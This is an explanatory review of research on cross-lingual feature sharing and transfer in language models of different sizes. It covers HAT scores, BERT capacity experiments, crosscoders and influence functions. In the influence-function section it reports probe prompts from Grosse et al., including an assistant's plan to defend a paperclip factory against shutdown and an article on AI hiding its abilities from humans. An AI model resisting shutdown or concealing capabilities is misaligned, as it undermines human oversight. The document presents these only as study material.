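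Within a model, the languages furthest from English tended to have lower accuracy and to benefit less from what the model could do in other languages (transfer). Lim and colleagues report that this link weakens with size, but it weakened only on some tests. On reading questions, the correlation between a language's distance from English and transfer into it was −0.5 in Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, −0.1 with 7 billion and 0.0 with 32 billion. On a test of common sense in ten languages, the correlation stayed between −0.9 and −1.0.

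Lim and colleagues provide more direct evidence by steering the models towards English, using a vector built from questions in English and in another language. In the smallest Gemma 2, this raised accuracy, while steering the opposite way lowered it. The gain was smaller in larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, steering towards English could make answers more consistent with those in English but less accurate. These results would make sense if large models depend less on an English-like space. Lim and colleagues offer two other explanations: large models have less room to improve, and simply adding a vector may not suit their internal states.

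Other results do not suggest that large models generally move away from English. English came first even in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, and most of the Mandarin words that Schut and colleagues examined in Gemma 2 27B passed through English. Lim and colleagues describe the same model as working in separate spaces. Both descriptions can be correct, because Schut and colleagues looked for English equivalents of single words and did not compare the probabilities of complete answers.

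### Accuracy across languages

More sharing should matter if it lets a model use in one language what it learned in another. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested this cross-lingual transfer in 20 models. One test, MGSMv2, has school maths problems in English and ten other languages. The table shows results for the four sizes of Gemma 3 and a small model from the next generation, Gemma 4 E2B. The last column gives their own measure of transfer, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score.

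| Model | Correct in English | Correct in other languages | Gap in points | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.6% | 25.9% | 24.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.3% | 72.9% | 13.4 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.0% | 88.1% | 7.9 | 91.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 93.3% | 4.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 18.0% | 13.0% | 5.0 | 53.7 |

Within Gemma 3, the gap shrinks to a sixth of its original size, which looks like strong evidence that larger models transfer more. But Gemma 4 E2B has almost as small a gap as the largest Gemma 3, and it solves only 18% of the problems in English. Its gap could not exceed 18 points even if it failed every problem in the other languages. If a model has an accuracy of *a* in English and keeps a fraction *m* of it in other languages, then

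gap = *a*(1 − *m*)

The gap is small if *m* is close to 1 or *a* is close to 0. In the other languages, Gemma 3 27B keeps 96% of its English accuracy and Gemma 4 E2B keeps 72%. The low scores may partly reflect how some models respond to this test's prompt, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a much more capable model, solved only 54% of the problems in those languages.

Low accuracy also explains why the gap widens with size on the other two tests. MMLU-ProX-Lite has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 29 languages. ECLeKTic has questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, with each question written in that language and eleven others.

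| Gemma 3 | MMLU-ProX-Lite: gap | MMLU-ProX-Lite: HAT score | ECLeKTic: gap | ECLeKTic: HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.7 | 58.4 | 0.8 | 48.2 |
| 4B | 3.6 | 67.5 | 1.9 | 56.4 |
| 12B | 7.0 | 71.6 | 2.1 | 64.1 |
| 27B | 6.4 | 77.2 | 6.5 | 63.8 |

On MMLU-ProX-Lite, Gemma 3 1B gets only 17% right in English, while guessing among the ten options would give about 10% in any language. On ECLeKTic, the same model gets about 5% right in the original language, so its score can fall by at most about 5 percentage points in other languages.

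The HAT score corrects for such differences in accuracy. Bajpai and colleagues put each question to a model ten times in each language. They record the share of correct answers in the source language, *s*, and the average share in the other languages, *t*. Then they fit a straight line through all the questions:

*t* ≈ *m* · *s*

The score is the slope *m* multiplied by 100. If a model can answer more questions in English and does proportionally better in other languages, its average accuracy rises but the slope stays the same.

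By this measure, transfer still improves with size, but more slowly than accuracy does. On ECLeKTic, Gemma 3's accuracy in other languages more than quadruples between 1 and 27 billion parameters, while the HAT score rises by about a third and does not increase beyond 12 billion. Even that rise is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the smallest and largest models overlap, though on MMLU-ProX-Lite they are clearly separate. The HAT score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on ECLeKTic barely rises with size, from 80.1 at 20 billion parameters to 82.2 at 120 billion, while accuracy in other languages rises from 18.0% to 25.4%. Both HAT scores are well above the 63.8 of Gemma 3 27B, and Bajpai and colleagues suspect that how developers train a model matters more than its size.

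Random variation can lower a weak model's HAT score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering any question correctly in any language, so transfer is perfect. In ten attempts per question, it will by chance get some questions right several times and others never, and these chance differences will be unrelated across languages. The fitted slope would be only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.009) = 0.53. Some of the rise in score with model size might therefore come from more consistent answers. When Bajpai and colleagues varied the number of attempts from 5 to 20 for Gemma 3 4B, the score changed by at most three points, so the effect is probably small for that model. It could be larger for the less accurate 1B version.

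Other studies of behaviour also find that gains slow down or are modest. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a test of knowledge transfer between languages, reports that larger models did better in every model family, but with diminishing gains. The gains were clear for questions about films and sports but small for music, where scores were already high. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier result on ECLeKTic, in which transfer in Qwen 2.5 rose only up to 14 billion parameters. *ATLAS* (2025) examines pretraining, where text in one language can help or harm a model's performance in another. Larger models made better use of other languages, but for pairs of languages that help each other, the benefit grew only modestly.

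### Conflicting results or different measures

These studies all concern sharing between languages, but they measure it at different points, from internal activity to the final answer.

| What the researchers compared | Models | Result in larger models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active on translated paragraphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an unnamed smaller model | more than twice the overlap | Lindsey and colleagues |
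| Features most associated with toxic text | Qwen3, 1.7 and 8 billion | somewhat more overlap | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Neuron activity on translated verses | BLOOM, 0.56 to 7.1 billion; Llama-2, 7 to 70 billion | translations more alike | Zeng and colleagues |
| Features active in maths solutions | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion | about the same overlap | Bogdanov and Huang |
| Location of attention heads for verb agreement | 12 models, 0.5 to 9 billion | no consistent trend | Gidi and colleagues |
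| Rise and fall of similarity over the layers | XLM-R, 0.27 to 10.7 billion; XGLM, 0.56 to 7.5 billion | same pattern | Del and Fishel |
| Nearness to English words | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion; Qwen 2.5, 3 to 32 billion | further from English | Lim and colleagues |
| Answers, adjusted for accuracy | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion | more transfer, levelling off on one test | Bajpai and colleagues |

Most of these results are compatible. In a large model, a French text and its Chinese translation might activate more of the same features, while partly different attention heads move the information and the middle layers favour words in the language of the text. Zeng et al. and Gidi et al. tested the same five BLOOM models, but Zeng et al. measured MLP neurons on the meaning of verses and Gidi et al. measured attention heads on verb endings, so even opposite trends would not contradict each other.

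The feature counts come closest to a real conflict. *Qwen-Scope* found more overlap in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, while Bogdanov and Huang found no increase from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. A slow increase could be visible over a nearly fivefold difference in size but lost in the noise over a difference of little more than twofold. The choice of layers may also matter, since *Qwen-Scope* found the most overlap in the middle layers, while Bogdanov and Huang tested only later layers in the Qwen models. The studies also used different texts. Toxicity features have to respond to a text's meaning, whereas many of the features shared near the end of a maths solution respond to its form. Running the same translated texts through several sizes of one model family, with unrelated texts as a baseline at each size, would help to separate these explanations.

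Accuracy is the least direct evidence about internal features. Bajpai and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Turning thinking off left the model's parameters unchanged but lowered its HAT score on ECLeKTic from 81.7 to 60.4, a larger difference than the one between the smallest and largest Gemma 3. About 96% of its reasoning on non-English questions was in English, although Bajpai and colleagues did not see it translate whole questions first. A model can therefore carry knowledge from one language to another through the text it writes, without sharing more features internally.

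## Capacity, data and training time as causes of sharing

Two reasonable arguments predict opposite effects of model size, which may be one reason the results are mixed. One is about capacity, or how much a model can store in its parameters. The other is about what a model has to learn before it has any features to share across languages.

### The capacity argument and its rival

The capacity argument begins with the premise that separate copies cost parameters. Suppose a model needs *c* parameters for what it knows about the world, and *s* more for the words and grammar of each language. With *L* languages, the totals are

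separate copies: *L*(*c* + *s*)

one shared copy: *c* + *Ls*

If there are five languages, *c* is 100 and *s* is 20, separate copies need 600 parameters and a shared copy needs 200. The second premise is that small models have few parameters. In this example, a model with 300 parameters has to share, while one with 1,000 has room for all five copies. The third premise is that training favours whatever improves predictions, so a model short of parameters gains by sharing. Small models should therefore share more than large ones. Lim et al. and Schut et al. both suggest explanations of this kind for their results.

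Limited capacity may put less pressure on small models to share features than it seems. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) found that features that were rarely active could overlap in the same few dimensions with little interference. French and Korean features are seldom active together, so storing both may take much less than twice the capacity of storing one. Even a model with room for separate copies may not make them. A second copy of a known fact would probably improve predictions less than a new fact, so a large model might use its extra parameters for something else. The argument that larger models share less because they have more room therefore needs a further reason why separate copies would help.

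The rival argument is that languages can share a concept only if the model has learned it. A weak model may predict which words tend to follow "small" and "petit" without representing smallness. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) found that concrete features form before abstract ones in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, which is trained on English text. After 1 billion tokens, the features that mattered for making verbs agree with their subjects included one for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans". After 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people, and after 286 billion, one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". If small models stop earlier in this sequence, they should share less across languages. That they stop earlier is an assumption, because the study followed models over the course of training and did not compare sizes.

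| Change | Capacity argument | Abstraction argument |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same text | less sharing | more sharing |
| More languages, same parameters | more sharing | no clear prediction |
| Longer training, same parameters | more sharing, as the model runs out of room | more sharing, as the model learns abstract concepts |

An increase in sharing during training fits both arguments, but comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text can distinguish them. Meta trained every size of Llama-2 on the same text, and Zeng and colleagues found that the larger ones respond more similarly to a text and its translation, as the abstraction argument predicts. Lim and colleagues found that larger models move away from English, which fits the capacity argument better, but their models differed in training as well as size.

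### From coarse concepts to specific ones

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes how extra capacity might produce separate features. Cammarata reports training versions of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, across a 300-fold range of sizes. Where a small network uses one neuron for many kinds of car, larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars.

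A language model might do the same with languages. A small model would have one feature for largeness, and a large model would have separate ones for "large", "grand" and 大. But the feature could just as well split by meaning, into features for tall, heavy and important things, each active in every language. Only the split by language would reduce sharing. A model could also keep the general feature and add one for each language. English and French text would then each activate the shared feature and one of their own, and the intersection over union would fall from 1 to 1/3 even though the shared feature was as strong as before.

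Cammarata also disputes superposition as an explanation for hard-to-interpret neurons. On this view, a network with little room groups related things together rather than packing unrelated ones into the same neurons. If that is right, separate copies do compete for space, and the first premise of the capacity argument is more secure than the toy networks suggest. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. The figure depends on what counts as one job, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages are lumped together, and that choice also affects how much sharing a study finds.

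The evidence is informal. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its comparison of sizes covers image networks, so it can't show whether larger models share more features across languages. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

A reply the following month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), compared language models of different sizes. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its loss, a measure of prediction error, from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If larger models only replaced each coarse neuron with several specific ones, the number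 needed for any one token should stay about the same, since only one of the specific neurons would be needed in place of the coarse one. Larger models therefore seem to also represent more about each token. inneratom-ai did not test whether the additional neurons are specific to a language.

### A small BERT and an oversized one

Multilingual BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Nothing marked which sentences were translations of each other, yet the model represents translations similarly. Dufter and Schütze (2020) suspected that a shortage of parameters was one cause of this similarity, and they tested this capacity argument in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*.

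The experiment used English and "Fake-English", an artificial language made by giving every English token a new number. The two languages have the same grammar and meanings but no words in common, so a model can connect them only through how the words are used. The training text was an easy-to-read New Testament of 228,000 words, in both languages. The smaller of two BERT models had fewer than a million parameters, and the larger had vectors twelve times as long and so roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

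To measure sharing, they tested whether a word's closest match in the other language was its counterpart, and did the same for whole sentences. They ran both tests at the input layer and at layer 8, then averaged the four results into a score between 0 and 1. They also removed some of what the two languages had in common. For example, BERT normally adds the same position vector to the fifth token of a sentence in any language, but in one variant each language had its own position vectors.

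| Training | Small model | Oversized model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Also separate special tokens, and no random words in place of missing ones | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The oversized model shared less in every row of the table, as expected if limited capacity causes sharing. When each language had its own position vectors, the model learned each language well but hardly connected them. So the effect of size depended on how much the languages had in common to begin with.

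The drop from 0.70 to 0.58 in the first row came entirely from single words. At layer 8, the oversized model matched 47% of words correctly and the small one 79%, but both matched 97% of sentences. The researchers also trained the oversized model with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) twenty times lower, so the models differed in more than size.

A larger problem is that the oversized model was too big for its text, unlike modern language models. It predicted the New Testament better than the small model did but did worse on unseen text, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training data. Even the small BERT had only about half a word of distinct text per parameter, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 had about 29 tokens per parameter. Dufter and Schütze note that it would be hard to build a model too large for 104 Wikipedias. Their result shows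 that excess capacity can reduce sharing, but large language models may never have that much excess capacity.

Too little capacity also hurts performance. When the researchers moved to real Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi, the BERT with under a million parameters performed poorly, so they had to use the larger design. They also cite the "curse of multilinguality", an earlier finding that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse. This supports the idea that languages compete for parameters. It also implies that sharing is incomplete, since adding a language would do little harm if the model could reuse almost everything.

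Changes to the text had much larger effects than changes to size. The small model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01 when the word order of every Fake-English sentence was reversed, and to 0.25 when English came from one half of the New Testament and Fake-English from the other, so that no sentence appeared in both.

### Different mixtures of languages

Harrasse and colleagues varied how much of the training text was in each of five real languages. They trained four versions of a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters. English made up 90% of the text in one version, 20% in another, and a share between those in the other two. German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally, so each had 2.5% in the version with the most English. All versions used tokenizers trained on equal amounts of the five languages, so that differences in tokenization would not distort the comparison.

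In all four models, features in the middle layers were active across more languages than those in the first and last layers. The same was true of a fifth model, trained without English on equal amounts of the other four languages. Its most multilingual features were in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore require neither a dominant language nor an even mixture of languages.

The mixture did influence which languages overlapped most. As English grew from one fifth of the text to nine tenths, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose only from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with each other, at about 89%.

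Harrasse and colleagues found no such rise and fall in a smaller model with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters. They suggest that the pattern appears only above a certain model size, which would support the abstraction argument. But the smaller model also learned from different text, simple children's stories in translation. A model with four layers also has little room for separate input, middle and output stages, however many parameters each layer has. Dufter and Schütze cite researchers who concluded from earlier experiments that BERT has to be deep to be multilingual. The number of layers may therefore matter more than the number of parameters. The flat pattern shows only that the small model's layers are equally multilingual, so the model may still share many features across languages.

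Depth could also matter because of tokenization. Even the balanced tokenizer split many Arabic words into small fragments, which the model had to reassemble in its first layers, up to layer 3, before it could work with their meaning. Those layers are a large part of a 12-layer model but would be a much smaller part of an 80-layer one.

### Informativeness and extractability

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason, missing from the capacity argument, why a model with enough capacity would separate its languages. If a model can easily identify the language of its input, and the language helps predict the answer, it will learn to rely on language early in training. It may then store what it learns separately for each language.

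They call the two conditions extractability and informativeness. A language is extractable if it is easy to recognise from the text. Greek has its own alphabet, so one word is enough, whereas a short Spanish phrase might look Italian. A language is informative if knowing it makes some answers more likely. Spanish texts, for example, mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. Informativeness can be expressed as the mutual information between the language *l* and the answer *a*:

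informativeness = Σ *p*(*l*, *a*) log₂ [ *p*(*l*, *a*) / (*p*(*l*) *p*(*a*)) ]

Suppose a model has to learn whether people were born in Bern or Madrid from texts in two equally common languages. If 80% of the people in the first language's texts were born in Bern and 80% of those in the second's were born in Madrid, the language of a text provides 0.28 bits of information about a person's birthplace. A model with no other information about the person can guess the birthplace correctly 80% of the time. If both cities are equally common in each language, the language provides no information and the guess is right half the time.

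To vary these properties separately, Blum and colleagues trained small models, most with about 2 million parameters, on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The facts were written in two artificial languages, which had different sentence patterns made of random words but used the same names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers tested whether models could complete the facts from this second group in the other language. Models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other.

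| What the researchers changed | Effect on the language | Recall in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Added facts to make each answer equally common in both languages | less informative | better |
| Added the same facts in the language where the answer was already more common | more informative | worse |
| Split the text into single characters, not whole words | less extractable | better |
| Kept single characters but put one language in capitals | more extractable | worse than with both in lower case |
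| Added sentence patterns, with no words that identified a language | less extractable | much better |
| Trained on ten times as many facts, or for ten times as long | none intended | no better |
| Made the model ten times smaller or larger | none intended | no substantial difference |

Balancing the answers improved recall even when no fact appeared in both languages. So a model can connect two languages without translated facts, although they help. Blum and colleagues suggest that translated facts help partly because they make the answers more evenly distributed, which reduces informativeness.

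To check what happened inside the models, the researchers compared the residual stream for the same answer in different languages with that for the same answer within one language:

unification score = average of [ similarity across languages / similarity within a language ]

The score is close to 1 if the model represents an answer the same way in both languages, and lower if the representations differ. The score had a 0.97 correlation with recall in the other language. An untrained model also scores about 1, because it has not learned to distinguish the languages, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of what the model knows.

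One model gave every year correctly in the other language but not every city, although it gave both perfectly in the original language. Capacity alone does not easily explain this difference, because it is a property of the whole model. Model size also made no substantial difference over a hundredfold range, which is evidence against both arguments at this scale. But the task may have been too easy to test them. Even the smallest model may have had room to store every fact twice, and a birthplace is not an abstract concept that only a capable model could learn.

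Real languages differ from the artificial ones in grammar, the spelling of names and much else, so Blum and colleagues also tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Languages that share more tokens with English should be harder to tell apart from it, and the models' answers in these languages tended to be more consistent with their English answers. The correlation between shared tokens and consistency averaged 0.69. When the original language was Chinese or Japanese, though, shared tokens explained less than 1% of the variation in consistency, perhaps because these languages share few tokens with any other. Languages that share tokens are also often related in other ways, so this test, unlike the experiments with artificial languages, does not isolate the effect of extractability.

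Differences in vocabulary size can also confuse comparisons between model sizes. A larger vocabulary contains more tokens that belong to only one language, which makes languages easier to recognise. Blum and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that some large models are no more consistent across languages than small ones because they have larger vocabularies. The larger vocabulary could then hide any benefit of more parameters.

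### Changes during training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can compare them to study the effect of more training while the model's size and mixture of languages stay constant. Zeng and colleagues found that as the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM trained, the language score of its neuron activity fell and the meaning score rose. The model also got better at choosing an English ending for a story in another language. The "key regions" of neurons most important to one language shrank and became more concentrated in the first layers. The researchers think that the model learns to convert text into a shared form with fewer neurons, but they call the reasons speculative.

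The final sizes of these regions suggest a more cautious interpretation of the shrinkage.

| Language | Share of BLOOM's neurons in its key region |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 9.4% |
| Vietnamese | 9.3% |
| Chinese | 6.3% |
| Hindi | 4.5% |
| English | 3.2% |
| Indonesian | 3.1% |
| French | 2.9% |
| Portuguese | 1.8% |
| Spanish | 1.5% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the large regions to unrelated languages with distinct writing systems. Script cannot be the whole explanation, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and Hindi does not. The size of a region also depends on how key regions are defined. A neuron that responds equally strongly to Spanish and Portuguese belongs to neither language's region, so a region can shrink because two related languages have begun to share neurons, even if the other seven have not. The rise in the meaning score is better evidence of wider sharing.

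Bayazit and colleagues looked at individual features in the 1-billion-parameter BLOOM after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. They used a crosscoder, as Bhatia and colleagues did for five languages, but theirs combined the three checkpoints, so that they could follow the same feature through training. To find out how much a feature matters for subject–verb agreement, they estimated the effect of switching it off:

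effect = *m*(feature off) − *m*(feature on), where *m* = log *p*(wrong verb form) − log *p*(right verb form)

The effect is positive if the feature helps the model choose the right form. The researchers measured this effect for six languages, took the ten most important features for each, and counted how many each pair of languages shared.

After 6 billion training tokens, many important features were specific to one language, such as one for the main verb in English sentences. The shared ones responded mostly to punctuation, though some shared features for meaning also appeared early, including one for "boss" that was active on "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". Overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese then fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, but by 341 billion it had risen well above its earlier level. A study that compared only two checkpoints could therefore have reported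 either a fall or a rise in sharing.

Better accuracy cannot explain the later rise in sharing, because the model was already about as good at agreement after 55 billion tokens as after 341 billion. Training may have replaced separate features with shared ones because this freed up room, as the capacity argument suggests, or it may have produced more general features that worked equally well.

The four European languages shared the most. They have a common alphabet, which encourages features for particular word fragments, and they mark agreement in similar ways. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets. In Hindi, a verb may agree with its object as well as its subject, depending on the verb's aspect, so the model needs information that it doesn't need in English. The separate features may reflect this difference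 in grammar rather than a failure to share. The study covers only one middle layer and a few kinds of agreement, and it estimates features' effects from gradients rather than by switching off every feature. The crosscoder also gives each feature a single activity value for all three checkpoints, so it can show when a feature became important but not whether the feature was active in fewer languages earlier.

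Dufter and Schütze also saw sharing rise late in training, when predictions had almost stopped improving. In the small BERT, sharing rose while the model was still getting better at predicting new text. In the oversized one, most of the rise came after the model had started to memorise. This fits the capacity argument, since the small model would run out of capacity first, but the difference in learning rates could also have changed the timing.

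These results seem to conflict with those of Blum and colleagues, whose models separated or unified their languages early and did not improve with ten times more training. One likely reason is that their models had learned every fact long before training ended, so there was little left to change how they stored those facts, whereas BLOOM was still learning from varied text. Early separation may last only when a model has nothing more to learn.

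### Separating size from the other causes

Data and training time have had fairly clean tests, though each covers a narrow range of models.

| Cause | Source | Model sizes | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each language | Harrasse and colleagues | 178 million | little |
| Informativeness and extractability | Blum and colleagues | mostly 2 million | little |
| Training time | Zeng and colleagues; Bayazit and colleagues | 7.1 billion; 1 billion | little |
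| Number of parameters | Dufter and Schütze | under 1 million and about 100 times as many | learning rate |
| Number of parameters | Blum and colleagues | about 0.2 to 20 million | not reported in detail |
| Number of parameters | Zeng and colleagues, on Llama-2 | 7 to 70 billion | number of layers, length of vectors |

Size is harder to isolate because a larger model usually has both more layers and longer vectors. More layers could increase sharing by leaving more room for a shared middle stage, but longer vectors could reduce it by leaving more room for separate copies of the same feature. None of these studies varied the number of layers and vector length separately in a model of more than a billion parameters.

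Training models of different sizes on the same text does not hold everything constant either, because the larger models get less text per parameter. Llama-2 had about 286 tokens per parameter at 7 billion parameters and 29 at 70 billion. If limited capacity causes sharing, the largest version should share the least because it has the most room, yet its neurons responded most similarly to translations. This is the best evidence here against capacity as the main influence in large models. But the largest version is also the deepest, and its depth could have produced the same result.

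## From matching words to matching themes

A representation is more abstract when it is similar for inputs that express the same meaning in different words. Translations are one example, but such inputs also exist within a single language. A scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew not to leave and a story about a man dying of thirst have few words in common, yet both concern the wish to go on existing. The argument that larger models share more features across languages assumes that they form more abstract concepts in general, which researchers can also test on English text alone.

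### Which training texts shape an answer

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating which training texts contribute most to a model's answer. In principle, researchers could remove one text, retrain the model and see how much less likely the answer becomes, but they would have to repeat this for millions of texts. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model instead. Training on a text shifts the parameters slightly, so that the text becomes more likely. If the same shift also makes the answer more likely, the text has a positive influence on it:

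influence = **g**(answer)ᵀ (**G** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **g**(text)

Here **g** is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-probability of the answer or the text changes with each parameter. The matrix **G** describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to parameter changes. Inverting it gives less weight to changes that would disturb many other predictions, and the constant λ keeps the calculation stable. An influence of 1 means one more copy of the text in the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

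In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most answers, they scanned at least 10 million training passages of 512 tokens each. To make this computationally feasible, they approximated **G** and considered only the MLP parameters.

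Influence also depends on how similarly the model represents two texts. For one token passing through one MLP layer, the gradient is the product of the layer's input **a** and the gradient **s** at its output. Leaving out the correction by **G**, the match between a token in the training text and a token in the answer is

match = (**a** · **a**′)(**s** · **s**′)

The match between two tokens is large only if the model is in a similar state while processing them and a similar change in the layer's output helps with both. If a text influences an answer that is worded quite differently, the model probably represents the two alike in at least some layers.

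### From "paper" to runaway AI

Many of the answers came from conversations with an early AI assistant. In one, the user asked for a plan to make many paperclips and told the assistant to reason like a superintelligent agent. The assistant's plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. The table compares texts that strongly influenced the smallest and largest models on this and other prompts.

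| Prompt | Text for the 810-million model | Text for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the production of many paperclips | the word "paper", over and over | an article on AI that might hide its abilities until humans can't interfere |
| Consent to being shut down | a news report on a government with "no right to continue existing" | the science-fiction scene with the ship's computer |
| Work out how many clips someone sold | a court case about the clips on a lift | a calculation of how many friends four girls have on average |
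| Complete a search program with meaningless variable names | the letters A, B and C, repeated | a search program in another programming language |
| Give a false answer about Canada's prime minister | a post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | a satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |
| Complete "Inflation is often measured using" | an explanation that names the Consumer Price Index | an explanation that names the Consumer Price Index |

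The contrast extends beyond single examples. For the shutdown prompt, the smallest model's top 20 texts all shared short strings of tokens with the conversation but had little or no connection to its meaning. For the false answer about Canada, the smallest model's top 50 texts all contained keywords such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 were political satire, fake news and parodies.

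Model size made less difference for facts and quotations. Even for the smallest model, the influential training texts often contained the fact needed to complete a simple sentence, as in the inflation example. For famous quotations, the 100 most influential texts contained near-identical passages at every model size. The shift towards themes therefore appears mainly in answers that the model can't take directly from a training text.

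In the largest model, the most abstract matches came from the middle layers. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the lower or upper third of the layers, the top text for the inflation prompt contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". For the middle third, the top text discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and other economic indicators without using the phrase. Harrasse and colleagues also found that the features active across the most languages were in the middle layers.

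The examples are somewhat selective. For the largest model, the paperclip text ranked fourth and the search program third, and the researchers left out texts whose influence came from only a few tokens. A bigger concern is that the assistant's answers came from a model larger than any of the four. An 810-million-parameter model would probably assign such answers a very low probability, especially their rarer words, so texts containing those words would help it most. This would also explain why influences were higher in the small model, at 0.910 for the repeated "paper" and 0.075 for the AI article. Some of the word matching may therefore reflect how improbable the answers were for the small model. Repeating the comparison with answers that each model wrote itself would help settle this.

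### English texts and Korean answers

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence carries over between languages, using the shutdown conversation and the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". For each model, they took the ten English texts with the most influence on the English version, translated only the prompt and answer into Korean and Turkish, and measured the texts' influence again. The texts had almost no influence on either translation in the smallest model, but their influence rose gradually with model size.

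For the shutdown conversation, this result partly follows from the word matching. A text that matters because it contains "continue" and "existing" would not be expected to affect a Korean answer. The sentence about water is a better test, because small models tend to draw on relevant texts for simple facts. Yet training on English texts about water would hardly have helped the smallest model complete the sentence in Korean.

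This is closer to cross-lingual transfer than to the overlap of active features, since it estimates whether learning something in one language would change an answer in another. The trend is in the same direction as the increase in overlap that Zeng and colleagues found in Llama-2. But it is based on two prompts and two languages, and the smallest model may have handled Korean and Turkish too poorly to benefit from what it had learned in English.

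### Reversed facts

Even for the largest model, a text's influence depended on word order, though much less on exact wording. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name George Washington. To test this pattern, Grosse and colleagues wrote training texts about invented facts, such as that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a text barely changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply. Deleting the description from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

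Translation showed the same effect. For a prompt with an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the 100 most influential texts also had English first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order in these texts cut their influence on the 52-billion-parameter model at least tenfold. In the example they print, the drop is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin half alone scored 0.020, so adding the English after it made little difference. The smaller models behaved similarly.

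They suggest that the lower layers interpret the words a model has read, while the upper layers determine the words it will write. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" would then change how the lower layers interpret the name, but not the upper-layer parameters that produce it. If so, a model can represent a fact abstractly in its middle layers and still recall it in only one direction.

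### Testing influence by retraining

Influence functions only estimate the effect of small changes to a finished model, so they could miss a text's contribution if it helped a new circuit form early in training. Models may therefore learn to reverse facts in a way the method can't detect. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain their models to check the estimates, because of the cost.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did retrain, using much smaller GPT-2-style models and up to 5.6 billion training tokens. They trained one model on all the data and a second after removing every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model passed a test, it had presumably learned what it needed from the removed sentences, so an accurate method should rank them highly.

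On average, the three versions of the method they tested favoured the removed sentences, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", removed sentences made up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked. The share was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. When the fact linked two names, such as Paris and France, most of the top sentences contained only one of them. A text can therefore rank highly because it shares a topic with the answer, without containing the relevant fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kowal and colleagues that the usual form of the method favours texts about generic concepts in the prompt over texts with the specific trait under study. Some of the themes in the largest model's list may be loose matches of this kind.

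A model can also learn a grammatical pattern from related sentences that don't contain it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this on 15 patterns. Removing influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. For "The boy hurt himself", the influential sentences included ones like "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive. Such indirect matches became more common for reflexives as the models and their training data grew.

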